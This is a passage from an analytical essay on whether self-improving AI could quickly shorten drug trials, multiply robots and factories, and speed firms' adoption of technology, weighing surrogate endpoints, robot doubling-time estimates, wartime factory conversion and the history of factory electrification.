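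In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asks companies that use AI to support decisions about drugs to show that the model is credible for the particular question they want it to answer. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, approves of this approach but insists that a prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug will help patients. Taken literally, this would rule out simulation forever. It would be better to judge a model by how often its earlier predictions of the same kind came true, which is how people come to trust weather forecasts.

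Hassabis seems to have this standard in mind. Hvylya reports that he told a podcast the real change will come once perhaps a dozen AI-designed drugs have gone through the whole process. Regulators could then compare the models' predictions with the results, and might allow companies to skip animal tests and speed up dosing trials. This plan still requires about a dozen drugs to go through ordinary trials first. Those trials could run at the same time, but clinical development takes seven years or more for most drugs.

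An AI developer may be able to build a track record faster by publishing predictions for trials already under way. Companies and universities report the results of thousands of trials every year, so the developer could have a long list of correct and incorrect predictions within two years. It could also predict the results of follow-up studies of drugs that people started taking in 2005, which would directly test predictions about year twenty. Regulators would have to compare the results with a simple baseline, as with virtual cells. If a fifth of new drugs get a boxed warning or leave the market within 25 years, a model that predicts that every drug is safe is right 80 percent of the time.

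Some trials also use simulation in the form of "digital twins". A model uses data collected when a patient joins the trial to predict how that patient would fare on a placebo. Researchers then use the prediction to remove some of the random variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer participants. If the correlation between predictions and real outcomes is r, the number needed falls by a fraction of about r², or about 25 percent when r = 0.5. The European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind in 2022.

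Recruitment took 16 months on average in 2025, so needing a quarter fewer patients would save about four months. Patients in an 18-month trial would still take the drug for 18 months. A perfect digital twin could replace the placebo group, because doctors have seen many untreated patients, but it couldn't replace the people who take a new drug whose effects nobody has seen.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows where AI design currently saves time. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing after about 18 months, far less than the usual time. It then tested the drug on people in the ordinary way. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of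 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

This is promising, but the groups were tiny, and a 12-week trial can't show whether people with a disease that usually kills within several years will live longer. Isomorphic Labs is further behind. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it had yet to start a clinical trial. The same article cites Fiona Marshall, the head of biomedical research at Novartis, who thinks AI could eventually cut five years from drug discovery but can't bypass safety trials in people. Discovery and preclinical testing take about five and a half years on average, so she in effect accepts that AI could remove nearly all the time before human trials begin, but very little of the time after that.

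### Early measurements in place of outcomes

An early measurement might predict the final outcome when a simulation can't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* explains that such measurements, called surrogate endpoints, make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Researchers call a surrogate endpoint validated once extensive tests have shown that it predicts how patients feel, function or survive. For example, doctors can judge an HIV drug by the amount of virus in the blood, and lowering blood pressure with several different types of drug has led to fewer strokes.

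The weakness of surrogates becomes clear if one splits a drug's effect in two:

total effect on the outcome = effect through the surrogate + effect through everything else

The early measurement captures only the first part. The second may be zero, or it may be larger than the first and in the opposite direction.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats, so doctors used suppression as a surrogate for survival and prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

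Torcetrapib failed in a similar way, although scientists understood its intended effect well. Pfizer designed it to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In a trial of about 15,000 people, it raised HDL by 72 percent and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by 25 percent. Both changes suggested that it would prevent heart attacks. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because 93 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 among those not taking it. The drug raised blood pressure and apparently disturbed a hormone that regulates salt, through effects unrelated to its target.

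Even an accurate model of cholesterol would have predicted that torcetrapib would succeed, but a model using a wider set of measurements might not have. Years later, researchers calculated a heart-risk score from nine proteins in frozen blood from the trial and found that it had risen within three months in people taking the drug. This is probably the best evidence for Amodei's hope that AI can find better surrogates, because a score based on many proteins can detect harms that the drug's designers weren't looking for. But the researchers already knew that the drug was harmful, and one success doesn't show how many safe drugs such a score would wrongly classify as harmful.

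Transformer describes a circularity in which AI could help validate biomarkers that would make trials faster, but the data to do so have to come from trials that run at today's speed. This is true for new biomarkers in new diseases, but it matters less where hospitals and companies have kept blood from old trials whose outcomes are now known. A capable AI could analyze those samples in months, if the owners agreed and laboratories could process them.

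Dementia is harder because amyloid, a protein whose build-up many researchers regard as an early cause of Alzheimer's disease, is a useful surrogate for some drugs and a misleading one for others. The drug verubecestat sharply reduced amyloid production, but people with early symptoms who took it did slightly worse on memory tests than people on a placebo. Antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, such as lecanemab, do modestly slow cognitive decline.

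### Records, genes and mice

Hospitals and insurers already hold decades of records, so researchers no longer have to wait for data on many older drugs. The main difficulty is that people who take a drug differ from people who don't, which misled doctors about hormone therapy after the menopause. Careful analysis can reduce this problem. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials. The correlation between its results and those of the real trials was 0.82 overall, and 0.93 for the 16 trials it could imitate closely.

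AI could run thousands of such studies and would probably find many unknown harms and benefits of old drugs within months. Records can also help with a new drug if it resembles an old one. For example, doctors have been prescribing drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 since 2005, and these drugs are now popular for weight loss. The next drug of this type will arrive after two decades of experience with similar drugs. But if a drug works in a completely new way, the records contain no data on it or on anything similar.

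Genes can provide even longer experiments, because some people inherit a variant that does roughly what a drug would do and have lived with the effect since birth. A study published in 2006 followed Americans for 15 years. Among the Black participants, those with variants that disable a gene called PCSK9 had 28 percent less LDL cholesterol and 88 percent less coronary heart disease than the others. The carriers were otherwise healthy, but there were fewer than a hundred of them, so the 88 percent figure is uncertain. Drugs that block the protein made by this gene reached the market in 2015, when this evidence of lifelong safety was already available.

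*Sources & Evidence*, from the newsletter deepphenotype, cites research showing that drugs whose targets have this kind of genetic support are about twice as likely to succeed in trials, or 2.6 times as likely in later data. AI could extend this advantage by searching the genomes and medical records of millions of people.

But a gene variant shows only the effect of changing the target. It can't show that a particular molecule also raises blood pressure, as torcetrapib did. It may also mislead about timing, since having slightly lower cholesterol for 60 years is different from starting a pill at 60. For many targets, suitable variants don't exist or too few people have them.

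Short-lived animals age much faster than people. A mouse lives for two or three years and an African killifish for about six months, so researchers can give them a drug throughout their lives. Such tests in mice would have given a useful warning about DES, a pregnancy drug that caused cancers in women decades later. Mice exposed to DES around birth later developed similar vaginal cancers, but scientists did these experiments only after doctors had found the human cases.

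Animal tests are less reliable when the animal's biology differs from ours. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in male rats through a process that doesn't occur in people, and because of the rat results, American packets carried a warning for more than twenty years. Mice don't naturally develop Alzheimer's disease. An AI might learn which animal results carry over to people, but it would again need examples in which the outcomes in both are known.

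Using several of these methods together should catch more harms than using any one alone. If four methods each missed half of all late harms, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss only one harm in sixteen. But their failures are related, because all of these methods, and any simulator that has to learn from them, are weak when a drug has a truly new mechanism. Such a drug has no past users, probably no trusted surrogate, perhaps no matching gene variant, and effects that no one has yet compared between mice and people.

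### How much of the wait could go

The easiest cases are old drugs in new doses, combinations or uses. People have taken these drugs for years, so their long-term effects have already occurred and are often in medical records, and existing models predict drug levels in the blood well. A capable AI could remove most of the remaining wait, and doctors could act on the results within months of full recursive self-improvement.

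For a new drug that acts on a well-studied target, AI could remove much of the wait for evidence of benefit. The FDA approved the first PCSK9 drugs in 2015 because they lowered LDL cholesterol, about two years before a large trial showed that one of them prevented heart attacks and strokes. Genetic data and health records can rule out some late harms from acting on the target, but not late harms from the molecule itself, though good design and broad blood tests might make those rarer. A sensible regulator could approve such a drug after a year or two of human testing and keep monitoring the patients.

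Simulation shortens the wait less for drugs that treat fast, deadly diseases, because the outcome comes quickly anyway. It would help mainly by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer patients spend their last months on one that doesn't work.

Most of the wait would remain for treatments that use new mechanisms to prevent slow diseases in healthy people. Ageing is the extreme case. As Asimov Press notes, proving that a treatment lengthens life would mean following large numbers of people for decades, and the cost has put investors off. Better measurements might predict after five years an outcome that takes twenty to appear, but confirming that for a new mechanism would mean following the first group of patients for the full twenty years.

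Later drugs with the same mechanism would benefit from what researchers learned from those patients. Good models could therefore mean waiting twenty years once for each mechanism instead of once for each drug, which would be an enormous gain over a century. In the first two years after full recursive self-improvement, this would hardly help the first drug with a new mechanism, and Favaro and Clark's sentence would still be true of that drug.

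## How fast factories and robots could multiply

Factory construction can be sped up. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* that Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. If robots could build factories at Tesla's pace, and those factories made more robots, industry could grow faster than any economy has before.

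Once a company has trained an AI model, it can start another copy within minutes on any suitable computer, while a second factory needs its own land, steel, machine tools and power supply, and costs about as much as the first. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, expect rapid growth in industry to start later than rapid growth in AI and to be slower at first. They point out that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years. Training data is also scarcer for physical work, because jobs like plumbing mostly don't produce documents the way office work does. They think it would take years to make millions of humanoid robots, even if someone designed a perfect one tomorrow.

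### Three stages of growth

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, which needs no robots, manual workers wear cameras and microphones while AI tells each of them what to do next, reorganises the factory and coordinates its suppliers. This could spread fairly soon after AI becomes good enough at office work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. They reach this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from bringing average workers closer to the best ones, a threefold gain from running every firm as well as the top firms, and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

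A tenfold gain seems too high. The gains overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they have good workers. They also own better machines, which AI can't supply by giving advice, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. Twice as many workers can't make twice as many cars on the same line unless they work an extra shift, and making ten times as many cars takes nearly ten times as much steel, glass and electricity. A tenfold gain might be possible in a badly run workshop with idle machines, but not in a steelworks that already runs day and night.

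In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories makes robots, their parts and the machines that make the parts, so the network can reproduce even though no single robot copies itself. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that the number of robots made this way might double in about a year.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* derives this figure in two ways in its appendices. One compares the value manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, these were $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion for American manufacturers. (The note gives them in billions, which must be a mistake.) If all of the added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. But the ratio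 leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, which would also have to grow.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would earn back its cost in five months. Forethought then lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, because new robots need new factories, which take longer than a few weeks to build. If AI also does the office work involved in making robots, Forethought's estimate falls to about a year or less.

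*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar calculation, with an annual return of 200 percent, and concludes that the number of robots could double within months even if their earnings alone paid for new ones. Outside investment could make growth faster. But a short payback time only shows that people would want more robots and could pay for them, not that anyone could deliver them. The calculation also relies on today's wages, which many more robots would push down.

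Forethought gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time, with about a year in the main text and "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over two years, a one-year doubling time would give four times as many robots, while a three-year doubling time would give only 1.6 times as many.

Growth should speed up as manufacturers learn. From other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the initial growth rate would double the stock in a year. If N is the number of robots relative to the start and t is time in years, then

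N = (1 − t × ln 2 / 3)⁻³

With learning, N is 6.4 after two years instead of 4, though most of the effect comes later.

The third stage is atomic-scale manufacture, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest conceivable doubling time for machines, because fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but fruit flies live on ripe fruit and don't have to refine ore or follow instructions. Nobody knows how to build a machine that reproduces like a fly and can also make a tractor. A superintelligent AI might work it out, but there is no good basis for predicting when.

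### What doubling does to a million robots

If N₀ robots double every D years, their number after t years is N₀ × 2^(t/D). The table starts with one million.

| Doubling time | After 2 years | After 10 years | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256 million | 1.1 billion billion | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 4 million | 1.02 billion | 10 years |
| 3 years | 1.6 million | 10 million | 30 years |

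The growth in the first row can't continue for ten years. Forethought estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, and ten years of that growth would bring the total to 1.1 billion billion, which is 11,000 times as many.

With a doubling time of a year, a million robots would become four million after two years. If each worked around the clock and did the work of three people, they could replace about 12 million workers, roughly the number in American manufacturing. The starting stock matters as much as the doubling time here. Starting with 100,000 robots instead of a million would delay every figure in that row by more than three years.

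Robots also wear out, which slows their growth in number. Without wear, a robot population that doubles every year grows at about 69 percent a year, compounded continuously. If robots are built at that rate but last only two years on average, about 50 percent of them wear out each year, so net growth falls to 19 percent and doubling takes 3.6 years.

Robot production can eventually grow only as fast as the supply of its slowest-growing component. Suppose each robot needs two hands and a battery. Factories can make hands for one million robots a year, and this capacity doubles every year. They can make batteries for four million robots a year, but that capacity doubles only every three years. For the first three years, batteries are plentiful and robot production doubles yearly. After that, it can grow only as fast as battery production. After ten years, factories can make enough hands for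 a billion robots a year but batteries for only 40 million. Extrapolating from the first three years would therefore overestimate robot production by a factor of 25.

Investors would respond to the shortage by building battery plants. The growth rate would then depend on how fast they could build them and which component ran short next.

### The robots of 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, keeps the standard count of industrial robots, most of which are arms that repeat a programmed movement. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, up 11 percent. The number in operation grew by 9 percent to 5 million, a rate that would double it in about eight years.

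The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a very small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed in 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). It counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

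Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one research firm's count of 19,100 robots shipped worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the head of another industry body, who claims over 40,000. The counts may differ partly because some of these robots have wheels instead of legs, and sources may disagree on whether those are humanoids.

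Few humanoid robots do factory work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) breaks down Counterpoint's figures: 33.6 percent went to entertainment, 27 percent to research and collecting training data, 19 percent to guiding visitors, 12.8 percent to manufacturing and 4.9 percent to logistics. The manufacturing share is about 2,800 humanoids in six months, or roughly one for every hundred ordinary industrial robots.

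The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Over 11 months, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of work, or about 72 parts an hour, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), which seems to rely on company claims. The robots worked for at most 16 percent of the hours in those 11 months, whereas the payback calculations assume that robots work nearly all the time. They may have been able to work longer, since there may have been little for them to do outside BMW's shifts.

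Independent tests of robots' skill are rare. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning team scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Better AI could raise such scores quickly. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that weak AI limits today's humanoid robots more than their hardware does. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, because robot hands have a much poorer sense of touch than human hands and the robots break down too often.

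Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings, so his figures imply a doubling every 9 to 18 months. He and Forethought disagree less about the growth rate than about when capable robots will exist and how many there will be at first.

### Waiting for chips, transformers and copper

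Robot factories depend on suppliers that grow more slowly. TSMC started building its first chip plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited about two and a half years for a large power transformer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from the request for a grid connection. S&P Global found that mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 had taken an average of nearly 18 years to go from discovery to production.

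AI could shorten some of these waits considerably. Much of the 18 years it takes to open a mine is spent on exploration, finance and permits, and existing mines can often expand sooner. Engineers could finish grid studies in days with good AI, though crews would still have to build the lines. Companies can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. In 2024, xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and bringing in portable gas turbines. But turbines have waiting lists too, and this approach may not work if many companies try it.

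### What wartime conversion shows

Using an existing building saved xAI time, and a government could save time by converting a whole industry's existing factories. The United States did this in the Second World War. American carmakers produced more than three million civilian cars in 1941. In early 1942, the new War Production Board ordered them to stop, and they made tanks, guns, engines and aircraft parts instead. The board could ban civilian products and ration steel, copper and aluminium, and Congress strengthened these powers in March 1942. The government also guaranteed sales and paid for many of the new plants.

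American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. Output of machine tools, the machines that make other machines, grew nearly as fast, from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942. Forethought's one-year doubling time therefore has a precedent, at least for particular products.

The economy as a whole grew by only about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, and some of that growth came from hiring unemployed people. Counting from the car ban also understates how long conversion took, because rearmament had begun in 1940. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, finished its first bombers there in the second half of 1942 and didn't reach about one an hour until 1944. It needed a new plant because no car factory was suitable for assembling large bombers.

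Manufacturers can scale up production of simpler products faster. In 2020, General Motors made 30,000 ventilators in about five months under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. But another company had already designed the ventilator, and GM didn't have to build new supply chains for most of the economy.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, models its robot buildup on wartime factory conversion. By mid-2028, a superintelligent AI is advising the American government, and a rival AI is advising China's. Both countries fear falling behind, so they set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move to the zones for high pay and follow the AI's instructions through phones and smart glasses. They convert car factories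 to make robots, which then help build better factories. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

The target of 12 million robots a year is about 20 times the rate at which the world installed industrial robots in 2025. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) puts US installations that year at only 38,000. But the target is modest by weight. Twelve million robots of 60 kilograms each weigh about as much as half a million cars, which is little more than 1 percent of the cars the United States and China make in a year.

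The harder part would be making enough precise gears, motors, sensors and chips. On the assumptions in Binder's Part 1, a server with eight AI chips could control about thirty robots at once, so twelve million robots would need more than three million chips that could otherwise run AI research. How much computing a robot needs is very uncertain, and many factory tasks would probably need far less.

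In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, distinguishes bottlenecks in AI progress from bottlenecks in automation, such as factory building times and regulations. The scenario depends on a government willing to act as if it were at war to overcome the automation bottlenecks. Without one, producing a million robots a month within about fifteen months of superhuman AI research seems very unlikely.

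### More output from old factories, or factories that reproduce

The robots in *AI 2027* come from an economy that is still mostly human. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) offers a way to describe such an economy, using the ratio of robots that other robots help make to robots that ordinary industry makes. While this ratio is far below 1, the robot population exists only because people keep manufacturing robots. The ratio rises as robots take over more of the work. Once robot-run production dominates, the number of robots may keep growing by itself or level off, depending on whether shortages slow production.

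AI could raise output at existing factories without new robots by scheduling machines better, finding faults sooner and helping a new night shift do skilled work. These gains could arrive within months, but they run out once the machines are busy all the time.

Binder has made the most careful estimate of how fast an economy of self-reproducing machines could grow. He uses official US tables of what each industry buys from the others, and adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, that technology otherwise stays the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. At today's rates of machine use, the economy would double every 1.2 years. Running the machines day and night would speed this up, but construction delays and costlier mining and energy would bring the doubling time back to 1.2 years.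 If people consume part of the output, doubling would take about 2.2 years.

But these speeds apply to an economy already organised for growth, which today's is not. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of American output today to about 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest route from one to the other while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years, or 2.4 years if all equipment runs around the clock. With realistic construction delays and saving, he expects four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long. Scrapping or repurposing existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, since people still use most of them and houses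 are poorly suited to factory work.

Binder is one of the strongest advocates of an industrial explosion, yet he finds that energy production could not double in the first two years even if AI and robots could do every job from the first day. Full recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee that they could. His model also assumes a perfect planner who never builds the wrong plant, but it leaves out better technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, he estimates that using plants more fully and adopting cheaper production methods from the past could cut the eventual doubling time to between four and eight months. This speed again applies to an economy that has already been restructured.

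Someone living near a machine-tool plant might therefore see enormous change within two years, while the country's total physical output grew much less. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects more people to work in factories during the boom, and physical goods to cost more at first because investors will be competing for machines and builders.

### Objections

The most common objection is that raw materials would run out. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. The human body also shows that a capable "robot" can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Binder finds that costlier metal mining hardly slows growth, though a fourfold expansion of the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* objects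 that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, but concedes that people would use less as prices rose.

Forethought's reply is convincing over decades but weaker over two years, because finding substitutes takes time. The first robots wouldn't need much metal, since even a billion would weigh about 3 percent as much as the steel produced in a year. Specialised materials are a more immediate problem. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

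Energy is similar. Forethought's figure for sunlight shows that there is enough to power vast numbers of robots, but not how soon anyone could build the solar panels. Binder assumes about one kilowatt per robot, so a million would need the output of one large nuclear reactor, and a billion would need about twice the average electricity output of the United States. An electricity shortage would affect smelters and data centres long before it affected the robots.

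The need for tacit skill, which people have but can't easily write down, is harder to dismiss. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, it could take decades to get the plants running again. Cotra answers that companies would train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Forethought's first stage would help, since workers wearing cameras would record much of what they do. But trial and error is slow in a chip plant, where a wafer takes months to pass through all the steps.

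Some physical tasks may also be hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model in which people keep a role even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. Binder doubts that this would matter soon, because if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument is weaker if the remaining task is hard for those workers to learn, such as repairing a machine that few people understand.

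There is probably enough demand to support this growth. Forethought expects people to want the comforts of the rich and an end to hunger, and rival states to want weapons. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a company deciding whether to build a robot factory still has to guess who will buy next year's robots and at what price.

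Safety approval could hold back robots that work among people. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* notes that factory robots have to meet standards for safety and durability, and a heavy humanoid that loses its balance can hurt someone. Forethought offers no real solution and accepts that people may choose to go more slowly. Binder argues that if one state bans the robots, investors will build in a neighboring one. Companies could also avoid much of the danger by keeping people out of the factory, but that is easiest in a new factory designed for robots, which they would have to build first.

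## How firms take up new technology

Banks, law firms and insurers could switch to a better AI model on the day it came out, without building a new factory first. It is less clear how much more they would get done, because their procedures and job descriptions assume that people do the work.

The best-known argument that firms will take decades to adapt to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four steps. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require changes to firms, laws and social norms. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet.

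Recursive self-improvement directly speeds up only invention. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks arise later, when people put AI to use, so they say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. If they are right, Favaro and Clark are right too. In a companion guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their worldview can look almost tautological, but it makes a testable prediction that even a sudden jump in AI capability would not bring a sudden jump in output.

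### Why use has to come before improvement

The four steps form a loop, because developers find out what is wrong with a product when people use it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in harder conditions, and that driving produced data for improving the technology further. But this took more than two decades, because developers can't let a car crash a million times. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

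Some of that delay comes from having to prove that the car is safe, which takes time even if it already drives well. About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the 3/n rule from drug safety, a fleet would have to cover roughly 270 million miles without a death to show that its true rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years, while 10,000 cars would need about six weeks. But no sensible regulator would allow 10,000 unproven cars onto the road, so the fleet grows in stages, each starting only after the results from the one before are in. Counting minor crashes, which are much more common, gives an earlier but less certain answer.

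Another example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was not much help to doctors who hadn't yet noticed the infection. A more capable AI might well have caught this mistake before the launch.

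Unwritten knowledge is a harder problem, and it would also make chip plants hard to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because of it, developers may have to go through the loop separately for complex tasks in each industry, or even in each firm. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data. Many firms can learn at the same time, but none can skip the process by copying the others.

### What held back electric factories

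Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Owners arranged the machines by how much power each needed and often stacked them on several floors to keep them near the shaft. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and saved little.

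The large gains from electricity came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers to make decisions. The economic historian Paul David described this change in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. By his account, the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Many owners had good reason to wait, since their old factories still worked and tearing them down would have been wasteful.

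Once electric power caught on, it spread quickly through American manufacturing, rising from 10 percent of the power used in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930, according to Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*. Among the North Carolina manufacturers in that study, those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) dispute David's explanation of the delay. They suggest that most factories gained little at first because electricity was still too expensive for them. They tested this with American data from 1890 to 1940 on industries in large urban counties. Early power lines couldn't carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants got cheap power first, and industries that used a lot of energy had the most to gain from it. If cost was the obstacle,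 productivity should have risen early in energy-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants.

Electricity changed manufacturing slowly in the country as a whole but quickly where it was cheap. Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had widened the productivity gap between industries with high and low energy use by about 10 percent. Nearby factories also reorganised, buying more machinery and employing a wider variety of occupations within ten years of electricity's arrival. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay that David had found.

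Economics blogger Noah Smith draws a general lesson from this in Noahpinion. He writes that technologies usually reach a threshold at which they become worth adopting, then bring a short burst of local productivity growth. He cites similar findings for computer-controlled machines.

The two accounts of electricity lead to opposite expectations about self-improving AI. If the obstacle was reorganisation, a much better model would help firms little until they reorganised, just as a much better motor would help little in a factory still laid out around belts. If the obstacle was that the technology did not yet pay, better and cheaper models would remove it. Many firms could then cross Smith's threshold at about the same time, because they get AI over the internet and don't have to be near a hydroelectric dam.

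The evidence from the dams favours the second account, but "fast" here means within a decade. Fiszbein and colleagues relied mainly on censuses taken every ten years, so their data usually cannot show whether factories changed within two years.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising can make a firm look less productive for a while. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

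If a firm with 100 employees and sales of $10 million a year assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI, its sales might fall to $9 million. Measured productivity, here sales per employee, would fall by 10 percent. But the ten employees would also have produced a better way of working, which might be worth $2 million to the firm. Accountants don't count this as output. If they did, the year's total would be $11 million and productivity would have risen.

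Two years later, all 100 employees are back at their usual work and sales are $13 million. The statistics understated the productivity gain at first, but now they overstate it because the firm is using an asset that doesn't appear in its accounts.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak early results, but a technology that never pays off would look the same at first. Telling them apart requires checking whether firms are spending time on reorganisation and whether early adopters eventually pull ahead. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found something like this among American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI before the recent chatbots. Productivity fell at first, especially in older firms, and longer-term gains followed.

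AI could also change the curve. The dip occurs because skilled employees stop doing their usual jobs to redesign the work. If AI agents did most of the redesign, the firm would lose less output and might finish much sooner.

### What surveys of firms show

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary by more than a factor of ten, largely because of who answers and how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of businesses, and the share that said they used AI rose from 5 percent in February 2024 to 18 percent in December 2025 and 22 percent in August 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, which mostly asks whether an organisation uses AI in at least one part of its business, got 88 percent in 2025.

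*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run most of the surveys. In the American and British surveys, staff checked respondents' identities and did not pay them, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

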